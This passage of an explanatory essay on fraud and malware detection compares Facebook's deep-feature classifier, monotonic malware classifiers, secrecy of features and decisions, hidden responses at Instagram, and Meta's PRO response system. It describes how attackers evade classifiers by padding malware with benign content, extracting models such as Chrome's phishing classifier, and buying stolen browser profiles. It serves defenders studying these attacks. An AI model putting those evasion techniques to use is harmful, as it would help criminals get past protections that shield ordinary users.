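The second stage barely improved the overall ranking of accounts. The chance that a random abusive account scored higher than a random legitimate one was 89% with one stage and 90% with two. Expert labels mainly improved the ranking of the highest-scoring accounts, which are the ones the system acts on.

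The 95% precision may not carry over to the live site, because half of the test accounts were abusive, compared with only about one in twenty accounts on the live site. If Xu and colleagues calculated precision without adjusting for this difference, the formula in the first section gives a precision of only about 51% there at the same threshold. Facebook must have set a stricter threshold for the deployed system. Over one month, experts checked random samples of the accounts it flagged, and the three-day average of its precision never fell below 97%.

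To measure what the system missed, experts also labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts every day and found that 3.8% were abusive on average. Xu and colleagues then added back the accounts that only the new system had caught, and estimated that 5.2% would have been abusive without it. By these figures, the system removed 27% of the abusive accounts that the other defences had missed.

The 5.2% is less certain than the 3.8% because it depends on the assumption that attackers would have created the same accounts without the system. Suppose a spammer keeps 100 accounts running by replacing the 40 that Facebook removes. The calculation would give 140 accounts without the system, but the spammer would have had only 100. But if the system discouraged some attackers from creating accounts, the true benefit was larger than the estimate.

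### Whether attackers adapted

Xu and colleagues report no signs that attackers adapted to the deep features. Over 30 days, the share of abusive accounts did not rise and the system's contribution did not shrink. Facebook had received reports of attackers adapting to earlier detection systems within hours, but no such reports since it launched this one.

A stable month is weak evidence that attackers had not adapted, because the deployment had lasted more than two years and they may have adapted long before the measurement began. Xu and colleagues explain that attackers and defenders who keep up a constant effort eventually reach an equilibrium, which would also produce stable results. Data from the weeks just before and after the launch would be a better test.

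The stable precision doesn't show that attackers failed to adapt either, since precision is measured only on flagged accounts and an abusive account that evades the system is never flagged. The lack of reports of adaptation is hard to interpret because engineers can easily see that spammers have reworded a message, but would struggle to see that an attacker had found a weakness among 20,000 features. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the system's decisions are difficult to understand. The system also missed nearly three quarters of the abusive accounts that reached it, so many attackers may have had no need to change anything.

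Deep features may still slow attackers down because they are costly to fake, but the published evidence doesn't show by how much.

A small trial can't show how attackers will respond to a new defence. Xu and colleagues note that attackers have no incentive to respond when the defence covers only a few accounts, so its results look good until the full launch. They partly address this by taking no action against a holdout group of flagged accounts, but Facebook doesn't do this for every type of abuse because it lets the abuse happen.

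They also discuss several ways to attack the system:

- **Accounts with few connections.** These give the system little to work with. Xu and colleagues reply that such accounts do less harm, although a new account that sends spam immediately could still be worth $1 to a spammer if other defences miss it.
- **Groups of fake accounts that befriend one another.** Fifty-one fake accounts can give each other 50 friends apiece at no cost. But a group with no outside friends looks suspicious, and a group with outside friends brings real people's data into its features. The attacker also doesn't know how a comparable group of real friends behaves.
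- **Framing an innocent person.** An attacker could surround a victim with abusive friends so that Facebook removes the victim's account. The victim would have to accept many of the requests, since unanswered ones don't count, and could appeal afterwards.

Facebook saves computing power by rechecking accounts less often the longer they have been active. This makes sense because old accounts are less often abusive, but it may be another weakness. It makes an old account more valuable to a spammer, who can expect to use it for longer.

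### Classifiers that harmless additions cannot fool

Attackers can easily change some features, but only in one direction. A ransomware developer can add any amount of harmless code to a program, but can't remove the code that encrypts the victim's files without ruining the attack. An ordinary classifier is vulnerable to such additions because it counts signs of legitimate software in a program's favour.

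Suppose a classifier gives a program 4 points for encrypting many files and 3 for deleting backups, and flags anything above 5. It subtracts half a point for each of several phrases common in computer games. Malware with both bad features scores 7. If its developer adds five of the phrases, it scores 4.5 and gets through. In 2019, researchers evaded a machine-learned detector in much the same way, by adding text from a computer game to known malware.

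A monotonic classifier prevents this. If *x* and *x′* are the features of two programs, and every feature in *x′* is at least as large as in *x*, a monotonic classifier *f* must satisfy

*f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x′*)

In the example, the classifier would have no negative points, so the malware would still score at least 7 whatever its developer added. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier.

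However, this holds only for features that attackers can't easily reduce. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) reviewed the 13 feature categories in an earlier classifier for Windows programs and kept 8, some in altered form. They dropped the IP addresses that a program contacts, because an attacker can easily switch to another address. They kept the files that a program opens, because an attacker can easily make it open extra files but can't easily stop it opening the ones it needs. They reversed the feature for a trusted company's digital signature, setting it to 1 when the signature is missing, because attackers can easily remove a signature but have difficulty obtaining one.

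Incer and colleagues trained and tested the classifiers in chronological order at five dates, using scans of 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. The ordinary classifier, with all the features, detected 74.6% of the malware on average with a false positive rate of 0.9%. The monotonic classifier detected 61.9% with a false positive rate of 1.0%. They call this loss of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. Some of it probably comes from the features missing from the monotonic classifier rather than from the monotonic constraint.

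They recovered most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a program if either one did. One such pair detected 73% of the malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. If every malware developer added as much harmless content as possible, the pair would still catch the 56% that the monotonic classifier detected on its own.

Monotonic classifiers still need retraining. One trained on scans up to March 2013 detected 57% of the malware in the next scans, but only 44% in scans from June 2014, when it also raised more than four times as many false alarms.

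Microsoft adopted the idea within months of the paper. It deployed its first monotonic models in late 2018 in the cloud service behind its antivirus product, Defender, and had three in use by July 2019. They run alongside the ordinary models, and another layer combines the results. Microsoft reported that the monotonic models detect less malware overall but catch some that the others miss. One of them blocked malware that the rest of the system would have let through, on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft didn't publish its total number of blocks or the model's false positive rate, so the figure shows that the model was useful but not what share of the protection it provided.

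### Whether the loss of accuracy is avoidable

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that using only features that are hard to change can't replace the constraint in detectors that examine a program without running it, because attackers can change almost every feature at least partly. They also prove that every detector immune to a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotonic classifier with suitably transformed features.

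One example uses two Windows functions that create files, CreateFile and CreateFileEx. An attacker who can replace one with the other can lower the count of either function but not their total, so a monotonic classifier can use the total safely. The proof implies that a more sophisticated type of model can't avoid the constraint, so designers have to find better features to lose less accuracy.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes MalSets, a detector for Android apps. MalSets uses a language model to turn each property of an app, such as a permission or a web address, into a list of numbers, then processes each list with a small neural network. For each position in the lists, it keeps only the highest value found anywhere in the app, and it adds up these values with positive weights. Adding a property to an app can therefore raise the sum but can't lower it.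 MalSets can also interpret properties that did not exist when it was trained, whereas most detectors ignore anything outside a fixed vocabulary.

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 and simulated attackers who inserted up to 100 pieces of code from legitimate apps into each malicious one. Attackers who chose the pieces at random, with no knowledge of the detector, got 62% of the detected malware past an ordinary detector, on average. Attackers with full knowledge got 96% past it. None of the attacks succeeded against a monotonic detector.

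In a further test, the attackers disguised all the malware, and each detector learned every month from 400 newly labelled apps, some of them disguised. The table shows F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | No attack | Disguised malware, monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets (monotonic) | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Same design without the constraint | 48.1 | 36.7 |
| DRMD, best existing ordinary detector | 43.6 | 32.3 |
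| MonoGBT, existing monotonic detector | 23.9 | 23.9 |

MalSets lost 20% of its F1 score to the monotonic constraint, and MonoGBT scored 37% lower than a comparable detector without it. Herzog and colleagues also built monotonic versions of two older detectors, which lost 23% and 65%. But under attack, MalSets beat its unconstrained version by less than 2 points, because the unconstrained version learned to recognise most of the disguised malware from the new labels. An operator who gets accurate labels every month therefore gains much less from a monotonic detector than one who has to wait for them. Herzog and colleagues did not test attackers who remove suspicious properties or tamper with the training data, and the constraint does not protect against tampering.

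Developers can also apply the constraint to a few features at a time. In a 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues required that gaining followers, with all else equal, never make a Twitter account look more suspicious. A spammer can still lower the score by adding followers, but has to pay for them. For low-cost features, the paper required that when the classifier is very confident that an account is malicious, no change to those features can reverse that classification. The features can still help in doubtful cases. A classifier that satisfied five such requirements detected 5.4% fewer spam accounts than an unrestricted one and had a 0.1% higher false positive rate.

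### Buying the costly features ready-made

All these defences depend on attackers having to build the costly features themselves, but attackers can also steal them or buy stolen ones.

A hijacked account has years of history and real friends. Those friends don't change when a phisher takes it over, so many of its deep features stay the same. The new devices and IP addresses can reveal the takeover, since Facebook's system treats them as neighbours too. Xu and colleagues trained the first stage on about 780,000 hijacked accounts, compared with 30 million fake ones. They report recall for all kinds of abuse combined, so it is unknown how well the system finds hijacked accounts.

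Malware developers can also obtain trusted signatures. A software company signs its programs with a digital certificate, which a certificate authority issues after checking the company's identity. Microsoft reported that criminals impersonate registered businesses to get certificates, and that attackers had signed some versions of LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies in 2019. For this reason, Microsoft's monotonic models ignore certificates. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers could not get a trusted signature, and they trusted only signatures from well-known companies that had signed at least 100 legitimate programs and no malicious ones in their data. An attacker could still pass that test with a certificate stolen from such a company, though not with a newly issued one.

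IP addresses used to be a useful sign of automation, because bots often connected from data centres and ordinary customers did not. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) describes how residential proxies remove this difference by sending their users' traffic through devices in people's homes, so that it reaches websites from an ordinary household's address. Earlier research cited in the paper found that web-scraping bots increasingly use these proxies to get past commercial defences.

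AI agents that browse the web for their users have made IP addresses harder to interpret. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) recorded such agents' visits to test websites. Agents running on a user's own computer had that user's address, with its good reputation. Among cloud agents, ChatGPT Agent always came from a data centre, while BrowserUse and Skyvern used residential proxies in the United States. A site that blocks data centres will therefore turn away some honest customers' agents and still let through bots that pay for a proxy.

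When someone logs in with the right password, many sites also compare the browser, device, location and typing speed with the account's history. If they don't match, the site asks for a further check, such as a code sent to a phone. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) describes an invite-only Russian market that sells criminals what they need to pass this comparison. Malware on the victim's computer collects passwords, cookies and the details that identify the browser, and sends updates when they change. The buyer loads this profile into a browser extension supplied by the market, which makes the buyer's browser look like the victim's. The market offered profiles of more than 260,000 people.

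Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, later measured the market's sales over 161 days. The market removes a profile from its list once someone buys it, so they counted sales by checking which profiles had disappeared. They estimated that it sold up to about 700 profiles a day, for up to $4,000, and took in between $540,000 and $715,000 over the whole period. Most sales happened within a day of a profile being listed, and hardly any happened after six days. Buyers took 1,193 of the 11,357 profiles in the sample, so a shortage of stolen profiles probably did not limit these crimes.

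At the highest daily figures, a profile cost a little under $6. A spammer who earned 30 cents a day from a stolen account would need to keep it for about 19 days to recover that price, and a site can cut that time short by reacting quickly to unusual messages. A thief who empties an account needs only one login. Even if only one profile in 50 led to a successful theft, the thief would profit as long as the average theft brought in more than about $285. Buyers on the market showed a disproportionate interest in profiles from North America and in those with access to cryptocurrency services.

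## Keeping features, scores and decisions secret

Features that are easy to change work only while attackers don't know which ones matter. Companies therefore hide parts of their defences. They can hide four things, and hiding each one disadvantages honest people in some way.

| Secret | What an attacker gains by learning it | What hiding it costs honest people |
|---|---|---|
| The features | A short list of things to change | A customer whose payment fails can't tell what to correct |
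| The model itself | Unlimited practice in private, with no queries for the company to notice | Outside researchers can't check it for mistakes or bias |
| The score of an item | Proof that a change helped, even if the system still blocks the item | Merchants and mail administrators can't set their own limits or see why a message went astray |
| Whether the system caught the item | The right moment to change tactics | People can't appeal against a decision they don't know about |

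Showing a malware developer the classifier's score makes evasion easier than showing only the verdict. The malware in the previous section scored 7 where the limit was 5, and lost half a point for each phrase from a computer game. If the developer sees only the verdict, adding a single phrase appears to do nothing, because the classifier still flags a program that scores 6.5. If the developer sees the score, they can find all the useful phrases by testing each one once.

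Bursztein explains that an attacker can also copy a classifier by querying it repeatedly and training a model on its outputs, and that this works against most kinds of model. Companies should therefore give little feedback, delay it, leave out detailed error codes and confidence values, and limit how many tests anyone can run. Because these limits usually apply to each account or IP address, attackers buy more of both, which Bursztein considers a major cause of the black market in them.

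### Responses that attackers don't notice

In 2011, Facebook hid the messages of suspected phishing accounts from everyone except the sender. Stein and colleagues give this as an example of how to lengthen the Defense phase of the adversarial cycle. A phisher could still discover the trick by messaging a second account of their own, unless Facebook recognises that account and delivers the message.

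Microsoft's advertising system, whose filters decided which clicks advertisers paid for, kept showing ads to visitors it had identified as fraudulent. *Click Fraud Detection* explains that any change would train the fraudsters. If the ads stopped, a bot's operator could keep altering the bot until they came back. With the ads still appearing, the operator's main clue is the payment, which covers thousands of clicks and so gives little indication of which ones failed. Freeman's 2018 talk also recommended responses that are delayed or invisible to attackers.

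Hiding decisions from users who aren't attackers is a mistake, because they can't learn from a decision they don't know about. Some Facebook users annoyed others without meaning to, for example by sending friend requests to many strangers. Stein and colleagues report that telling these users how to use the site better substantially improved their behaviour.

A silent response also hides the defender's mistakes. An honest person whose messages disappear may assume that friends aren't replying and never complain, whereas a customer whose payment fails knows that something went wrong.

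### An experiment on Instagram

A company normally treats all its attackers alike, so it can't tell whether a hidden response keeps working longer than a visible one. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment at Instagram that could test this. The team came from the University of California, San Diego, and Facebook, which owns Instagram.

The targets were businesses that sold popularity on Instagram. Customers handed over their passwords, and the service's software used their accounts to follow people and "like" photos. Boostgram, which charged $99 a month, and the related services Instalex and Instazood made customers' accounts follow strangers in the hope that some would follow back. Hublaagram made its customers' accounts follow and like one another. Together, these services took in more than $1 million a month.

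DeKoven and colleagues set a daily limit on activity from the networks that the services used. On networks that ordinary users shared, they set the limit at a level that 99% of ordinary accounts stayed below. They then divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups and applied different responses for six weeks in 2017:

- In one group, Instagram immediately blocked any follows and likes above the limit.
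- In another, it let the extra follows through and removed them a day later. It couldn't do this with likes.
- In a control group, it did nothing.

All the services noticed the blocked follows immediately. They cut each account's follows to just below the limit and kept testing where it was. The reaction looked automatic, and the researchers found publicly available code for one service that could detect blocks. Only Hublaagram reacted to blocked likes, and it took about three weeks, perhaps because it first had to write software to detect them.

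No service reacted to the delayed removals. Blocking and delayed removal both held follows to the same limit in the end, but only blocking revealed that limit to the services.

Attackers may ignore a defence that affects only a tenth of their accounts, so the researchers next applied the responses to 90% of them. Boostgram still didn't react during a week of delayed removal, but it cut its follows to the limit when Instagram switched to blocking.

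Instagram then kept the wider measures running for months, blocking likes and removing follows after a one-day delay. All the services eventually avoided the blocks by moving their likes to other networks, one of them through a large set of proxies. Hublaagram couldn't maintain a supply of unblocked likes and follows, and it stopped taking payments. Instalex and Instazood eventually moved their follows back to the original network, where Instagram was removing them, so they had apparently not worked out that the removals were happening there.

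This is good evidence that attackers learn faster from a visible response than from a hidden one, because the same services faced both at the same time. It is weaker evidence that the hidden response did the services much harm. Boostgram's customers wanted strangers to follow them back. If a stranger did so within a day, the customer already had what they paid for, and Boostgram offered to undo the original follows afterwards. Delayed removal may therefore have gone unnoticed partly because many customers didn't want to keep the follows it removed.

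Hublaagram didn't react either, even though its customers received the follows directly and did lose them. But it earned most of its money from likes. DeKoven and colleagues conclude that such measures last longest when they don't visibly undermine the service's business.

Delay also harms recipients. Strangers still got notifications from fake followers, and the follows stayed up for a day. That is tolerable for a follow, but a phishing message can do its damage within minutes, so a company that wants to hide its response to phishing has to hide the message from its recipients.

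### A mass suspension on Twitter

Once a company openly acts against attackers, they know something has changed, even if they don't know what gave them away. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) reported on 27 merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts. The researchers bought more than 120,000 accounts and built a classifier from the traces each merchant's software left when it registered them.

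The patterns were stable for long periods while the merchants didn't know about the classifier. For one merchant, two early purchases were enough to recognise the accounts it sold for the rest of the study. Several other merchants changed their software around October and January.

Twitter then suspended about 95% of the merchants' accounts. The researchers immediately ordered another 14,067 accounts, 90% of which Twitter had already suspended. When asked for replacements, one merchant wrote, "Don't know what twitter has done". Two weeks later, the researchers ordered 6,879 more, and Twitter had suspended only 54% of them.

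Twitter had cleared out existing accounts but was not yet running the classifier on new registrations, so merchants could restock without changing their software. The fall from 90% to 54% therefore doesn't measure how long they needed to learn the secret.

### Models that run on the attacker's computer

A browser or antivirus program can stop a threat before it reaches the user, but everything it needs to do so is on the user's computer. Attackers can install the same program and study it for as long as they like.

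Google's Chrome browser contained a classifier that scored each page a user visited. Chrome treated pages that scored below 0.5 as legitimate and queried Google's servers about the rest, which the servers could analyse more thoroughly. The classifier had 2,130 scoring rules built from 1,009 features. Google disguised the features with hashes, which are codes that nobody can directly turn back into the original text.

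*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) showed that hashing the features gave little protection, because many of them were ordinary words that could be guessed. Within a dozen hours, the researchers identified 815 features and, from those, 1,807 of the rules (84.8%). They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and every one scored below 0.5, so the browser never requested a closer check from Google's servers.

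Seven years later, *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, by Miao, Feng and colleagues, showed that the 2016 technique still worked against that classifier. Google had by then added a second one that judged a picture of the page. Miao and colleagues, who included several of the 2016 researchers, extracted that model too and got all 135 of their test pages past it. Simple changes to the model let it catch most of those pages again.

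Chrome's protection remained useful even after its model became known. In July 2022, six years after Liang and colleagues published their results, Chrome was still showing more than 3.5 million warnings a week. Some of those came from a list of known phishing addresses, so the figure doesn't show how much the classifiers contributed. But it fits the evidence in the first section that most phishers rely on old, simple tricks and don't study the detector.

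The model in Cylance's antivirus program relied too heavily on a few details that it associated with legitimate software, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). SC Media traced this to a popular video game, whose files Cylance had marked as safe, perhaps to avoid false alarms. Researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found the bias by studying the program, then used material from the game to disguise known malware. They reported that this worked for about 85% of the files they tested, while Cylance reported 50% in its own tests. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass".

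Secrecy had hidden the flaw from customers as well as criminals. Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019, without naming the game, and Cylance released a fix three days later. The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop this trick but thought the remaining features almost certainly left room for others. It based this judgement on research into other neural networks, such as those that recognise faces, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether files are harder to manipulate.

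### Scores attached to returned mail

Proofpoint's mail filter for organisations wrote spam scores into the hidden technical header of each message, where customers' other systems could use them. If a message went to an address that didn't exist, a badly configured mail system could return it to the sender with the scores still attached. A public catalogue of security flaws listed the problem under a 2019 number. According to the entry, an attacker could collect enough scores to build a copy of the model and then write messages that the real one would favour.

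In Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company rated the flaw as low in severity. It gave several reasons:

- The copied model judged only spam, and played no part in detecting malware.
- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would soon be out of date.
- Most customers also used a newer engine, which continually changed its scoring and scored each recipient's mail differently.

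These are sensible reasons to expect a copy to lose value quickly, but Proofpoint published no test of this. Frequent updates help only if they change the parts of the model that the attacker copied. For example, a new rule about one spam campaign may not change how the model scores ordinary words.

Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to non-existent addresses, which stops the leak without harming honest senders. It described removing the scores from all messages as optional. Filtering would work just as well without them, but administrators could no longer see how the filter had scored a message, which would make it harder to find out why an invoice, for example, never arrived.

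### Testing malware on public scanners

An antivirus company can hide its features, model and scores, but it can't easily hide its verdicts. VirusTotal, the source of many of the labels in earlier sections, is a website where anyone can upload a file and see which of several dozen antivirus programs flag it. This gives people who receive a suspicious attachment a useful second opinion, but it also lets malware developers test their files against most of the industry at once.

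Research cited by Saul and colleagues found that malware developers often upload early versions of their programs, read the results, and revise the code until nothing flags it. They go through the Mutate phase of the adversarial cycle before the attack begins, when defenders have no victims' reports to learn from. This helps explain why new malware can get past many antivirus programs on its first day.

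A malware developer who tests a file on VirusTotal gives defenders an early sample, because VirusTotal shares uploaded files with antivirus companies. The underground testing services that Bursztein describes avoid this if they keep the files to themselves. Antivirus companies can also leave some checks out of the version they supply to VirusTotal, such as those that run on their own servers or watch what a program does. The full product may therefore still detect a file that had no detections on VirusTotal.

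Closing VirusTotal to the public would slow some malware developers and push others to underground services. It would also take the verdicts away from honest users and the researchers who rely on them.

### What companies owe the people they flag

In the payment example in the first section, about six in seven flagged payments were honest. If the company explained every flag, most explanations would go to honest customers, which is a strong reason to explain. But a fraudster can use an explanation in every later attempt and share it with others, while an honest customer uses it once.

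European law now limits how much a company can keep secret. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria that the person must get an understandable account of how the company used their data to reach the result, and that a bare formula isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrets has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The company can therefore still keep its model secret from the public, but its features are harder to keep secret.

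Under the Digital Services Act, a social platform that removes a post or makes it less visible must tell the user why and whether it used automated means. The law exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which covers ordinary spam. A scam aimed at a few people may not be exempt, in which case a platform that hid the posts without telling the scammer would be breaking the law.

The EU's AI Act gives payment companies more freedom to keep their fraud detection secret. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems. Its list of such systems includes credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

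### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key, a short secret that users can easily replace. Cryptographers still follow this principle, and it is the standard objection to any defence that depends on a hidden design.

The objection is a serious one here. Designs leak, as Google, Cylance and Proofpoint each found, and a company can't replace a whole classifier as quickly as a key. Outsiders also examine hidden designs less, so a flaw can survive until an attacker finds it. Liang and colleagues point out that defences against evasion generally assume that the model stays confidential or that the company can update it in time, and that neither assumption is safe for a model that runs on users' computers.

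A good cipher can be public because its key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all, but a fraud classifier has nothing that works like a key. It has to let honest behaviour through, and honest behaviour is no secret, so a fraudster who knows exactly which features it checks needs to imitate honest customers only in those respects. Publishing the design therefore always helps the attacker somewhat, however good the design is. In these cases, the nearest thing to a key is the scoring in Proofpoint's newer engine, which keeps changing and differs between recipients.

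Secrecy can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails, because an attacker earns nothing while a hidden response is working. The spammer from the first section earns $500 in ten hours of control and pays $300 to build each new version. Suppose running costs are another $100 a day. If the response is visible and the spammer launches a new version every day, the profit is $100 a day. If a hidden response keeps the spammer sending useless messages for another six days, each version has to cover a week of running costs, and the spammer loses $500 a week even though the classifier is no more accurate.

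The two positions mostly concern different secrets, so they conflict less than they seem to. Kerckhoffs's argument is strongest for the features and the model. A company should test these as if attackers already had a copy, and should prefer features that stay useful once known. The argument from delay is strongest for decisions, because each one is new and leaking one doesn't expose the rest. There is also better evidence about the effect of hiding decisions. Instagram compared hidden decisions with visible ones using a control group, whereas the Chrome, Cylance and Proofpoint cases show that models and scores can leak but not how much longer a classifier lasts when they don't.

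## Choosing a response other than blocking

A company has to decide how severe a response should be, as well as whether attackers should notice it. If blocking is the only response, changing the classifier's threshold to catch more abuse also blocks more honest people. To reduce both missed abuse and wrongful blocks, the company needs a better classifier, which takes time to build.

A third option, adding friction, eases this tradeoff. Suppose a site has scored 1,000 accounts, and in the coming week each spam account would post 100 spam messages and each honest account 10 ordinary ones. Disabling an account stops all its posts. Showing it a CAPTCHA stops 60% of spam, but also 10% of honest posts because some people give up.

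| Score | Spam accounts | Honest accounts | Disable: spam stopped | Disable: honest posts lost | CAPTCHA: spam stopped | CAPTCHA: honest posts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 10 | 9,000 | 100 | 5,400 | 10 |
| Medium | 40 | 60 | 4,000 | 600 | 2,400 | 60 |
| Low | 8 | 792 | 800 | 7,920 | 480 | 792 |

Suppose the site is willing to lose at most 200 honest posts a week. If it can only disable accounts, it can act only on the high-scoring group, and 4,800 spam messages get through. If it also shows a CAPTCHA to the medium group, the same classifier lets it halve the remaining spam to 2,400 while losing 160 honest posts in total.

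### Predictive Response Optimization

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built a system called PRO that chooses among such responses automatically. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Predictive Response Optimization* and argue that the aim of fighting abuse is to choose good actions, and that classifying accounts is only a step towards this.

An ordinary classifier can't learn the best response from past examples, because the company sees only what happened after the response it chose. If it showed an account a CAPTCHA, it doesn't know what the account would have done after a warning. PRO therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the results.

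For each account *e*, PRO picks an action *a* from a fixed list that includes doing nothing. Ideally, the choices would

minimise Σ Abuse(*e*, *a*), subject to Σ Cost<sub>*j*</sub>(*e*, *a*) ≤ *B*<sub>*j*</sub> for every cost *j*

The sums run over all accounts. Abuse is the difference in later abuse between taking the action and doing nothing. Each cost is one kind of harm or expense, such as lost honest posts or money spent on text messages, and *B*<sub>*j*</sub> is the company's budget for it. Doing nothing counts as zero on every measure, so at least one choice is always within the budgets.

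Solving this for all accounts together would take too long for decisions that a site has to make at once. PRO instead gives each cost a weight *w*<sub>*j*</sub> and handles each account separately, choosing the action with the lowest value of

Abuse(*e*, *a*) + Σ *w*<sub>*j*</sub> × Cost<sub>*j*</sub>(*e*, *a*)

In the spam example there is only one cost, and *w* is the number of spam messages the site would tolerate to save one honest post. PRO works in three steps:

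1. **Predict.** A separate model for each pair of action and measure predicts the result from the account's features, such as its age, its classifier scores and the responses it has already received. The spam example has three actions and two measures, so it needs six models. Meta retrains them daily, mostly on recent data.
2. **Explore.** Each prediction comes with an estimate of its uncertainty. PRO draws a random value from the range of likely results for each action and takes the action with the best draw.
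3. **Adjust the weights.** PRO tries out different weights on a sample of the previous day's accounts. It keeps the set that should allow the least abuse while staying within every budget.

With a weight of 10, each net benefit in the example is the spam stopped minus ten times the honest posts lost.

| Score | Nothing | CAPTCHA | Disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 5,300 | 8,000 |
| Medium | 0 | 1,800 | −2,000 |
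| Low | 0 | −7,440 | −78,400 |

PRO would disable the high group, show the medium group a CAPTCHA and leave the low group alone, which stays within the budget of 200 lost posts. With a weight of 2, it would also disable the medium group. That would lose 700 honest posts, so the third step would raise the weight.

The random draws let PRO try new responses. In the medium group, a CAPTCHA has an estimated net benefit of 18 per account, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose engineers add a warning message with an initial estimated benefit of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. The warning will win about one draw in five. As results come in, its estimate becomes more certain, and PRO keeps using it often only if it works better than the CAPTCHA.

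Exploration also partly serves as a holdout, since PRO sometimes takes no action on an account that it would normally act on. But it doesn't set aside a fixed share of accounts for this, and once its estimates strongly indicate that doing nothing is worse, it may almost never choose that option.

### Results on Instagram and Facebook

Wilson and colleagues tested PRO on scraping, the automated copying of users' data from a site. They measured abuse by counting requests identified as scraping, giving more weight to those that returned more personal information. They measured harm to users by any drop in the number of days an account was active and by the number of days on which its owner reported a bug, as an honest user might after an unjustified challenge.

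The possible responses included ending the suspicious session, making the user log in again, sending the account through a recovery procedure for hijacked accounts, and disabling it temporarily. On Instagram, PRO could also show a warning or a CAPTCHA, or send a code by text message.

The experiment covered accounts that at least one of Meta's automation classifiers had flagged at a threshold that gave 90% precision. Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned half of them to PRO and half to the hand-written rules that each site already used. Each half had about 546,000 accounts on Instagram and 495,000 on Facebook. The results are averages per account over two weeks in September and October 2023.

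| Measure | Instagram, rules | Instagram, PRO | Facebook, rules | Facebook, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scraping requests | 16,700 | 6,830 (−59%) | 3,540 | 3,380 (−4.5%) |
| Days active | 2.94 | 2.98 (+1.4%) | 3.26 | 3.25 (−0.4%) |
| Days with a bug report, per 1,000 accounts | 2.5 | 2.8 (+12%) | 1.20 | 0.96 (−20%) |

The changes in bug reports could easily be chance, and so could the small fall in active days on Facebook.

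The gap between 59% and 4.5% comes largely from the rules that PRO replaced. Instagram's rule disabled any account whose highest automation score passed a limit and did nothing to the others. Facebook's rules disabled a high-scoring account only if it also looked abusive, was new or had recently gone through recovery, and sent the rest through the recovery procedure. Meta had also built PRO for Instagram first and spent less effort adapting it to Facebook. The three extra kinds of friction on Instagram may have helped too, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

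A company that already varies its responses should therefore expect a result closer to Facebook's, which was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04).

The evidence that PRO did no harm to honest users is weaker than the evidence that it reduced scraping. About nine in ten of the accounts in the experiment were automated, so the average number of active days mostly reflects bot activity. If the honest tenth had lost 4% of their active days, the average would have fallen by only 0.4%, about as much as it fell on Facebook. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with "power users", honest people whose heavy use looks automated. There are so few of them that treating them too harshly barely changes the overall figures.

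The measure of abuse can also miss scraping, because it relies on rules to recognise it. One such rule matches the name that a common programming tool sends with its requests. If a challenge prompted a scraper to change that name, the scraper might seem to have stopped.

### Adding costs and dropping failed responses

Sending codes by text message costs money, so engineers on Instagram added that spending to PRO as a new cost. In a randomised test with nearly 1.3 million accounts in each group, spending on text messages fell by 80% and scraping didn't change significantly. PRO sent codes only to the accounts on which they worked best and used similarly effective responses for the rest.

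Engineers also saw signs that PRO was too harsh on people who used Instagram through a phone's web browser, so they made it count lost active days there as a harm. Days active on the mobile website rose by 68%, and scraping fell by 12%. Wilson and colleagues summarise the first result as a 68% fall in user churn, although they measured days active rather than users leaving. They compared the week before the change with a week just after it, without a control group, so something else may have caused part of the rise.

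PRO also stopped using responses that no longer worked. A bug in a check that asked people to upload photos of their faces left some users unable to get back into their accounts. Two days after engineers observed the bug, PRO had stopped using the check without manual intervention.

Attackers caused a similar change in the spring of 2023. Meta had added a warning that Instagram users had to acknowledge before continuing. In a two-week test, the warning reduced scraping by 15%. PRO chose it 13% of the time during the test, but only 4% of the time a month later, after a wider release. Some scrapers were resuming almost immediately after the warning appeared, so they had evidently learned to get past it. Unlike Instagram's delayed removal of fake follows, a warning immediately shows attackers that they need to change something.

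The drawback of this flexibility is that PRO performs worse while it learns. When Meta added another response on Facebook, which limited an account to a single login at a time, PRO's choices fluctuated for about a month. During that time, there was more scraping than there would have been without the new response, and people used the site less. PRO's choices then stabilized, and automated requests ended up 3% lower. Meta had about a million accounts in each group, so a smaller company might take much longer to learn as much.

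### How CAPTCHAs wore out

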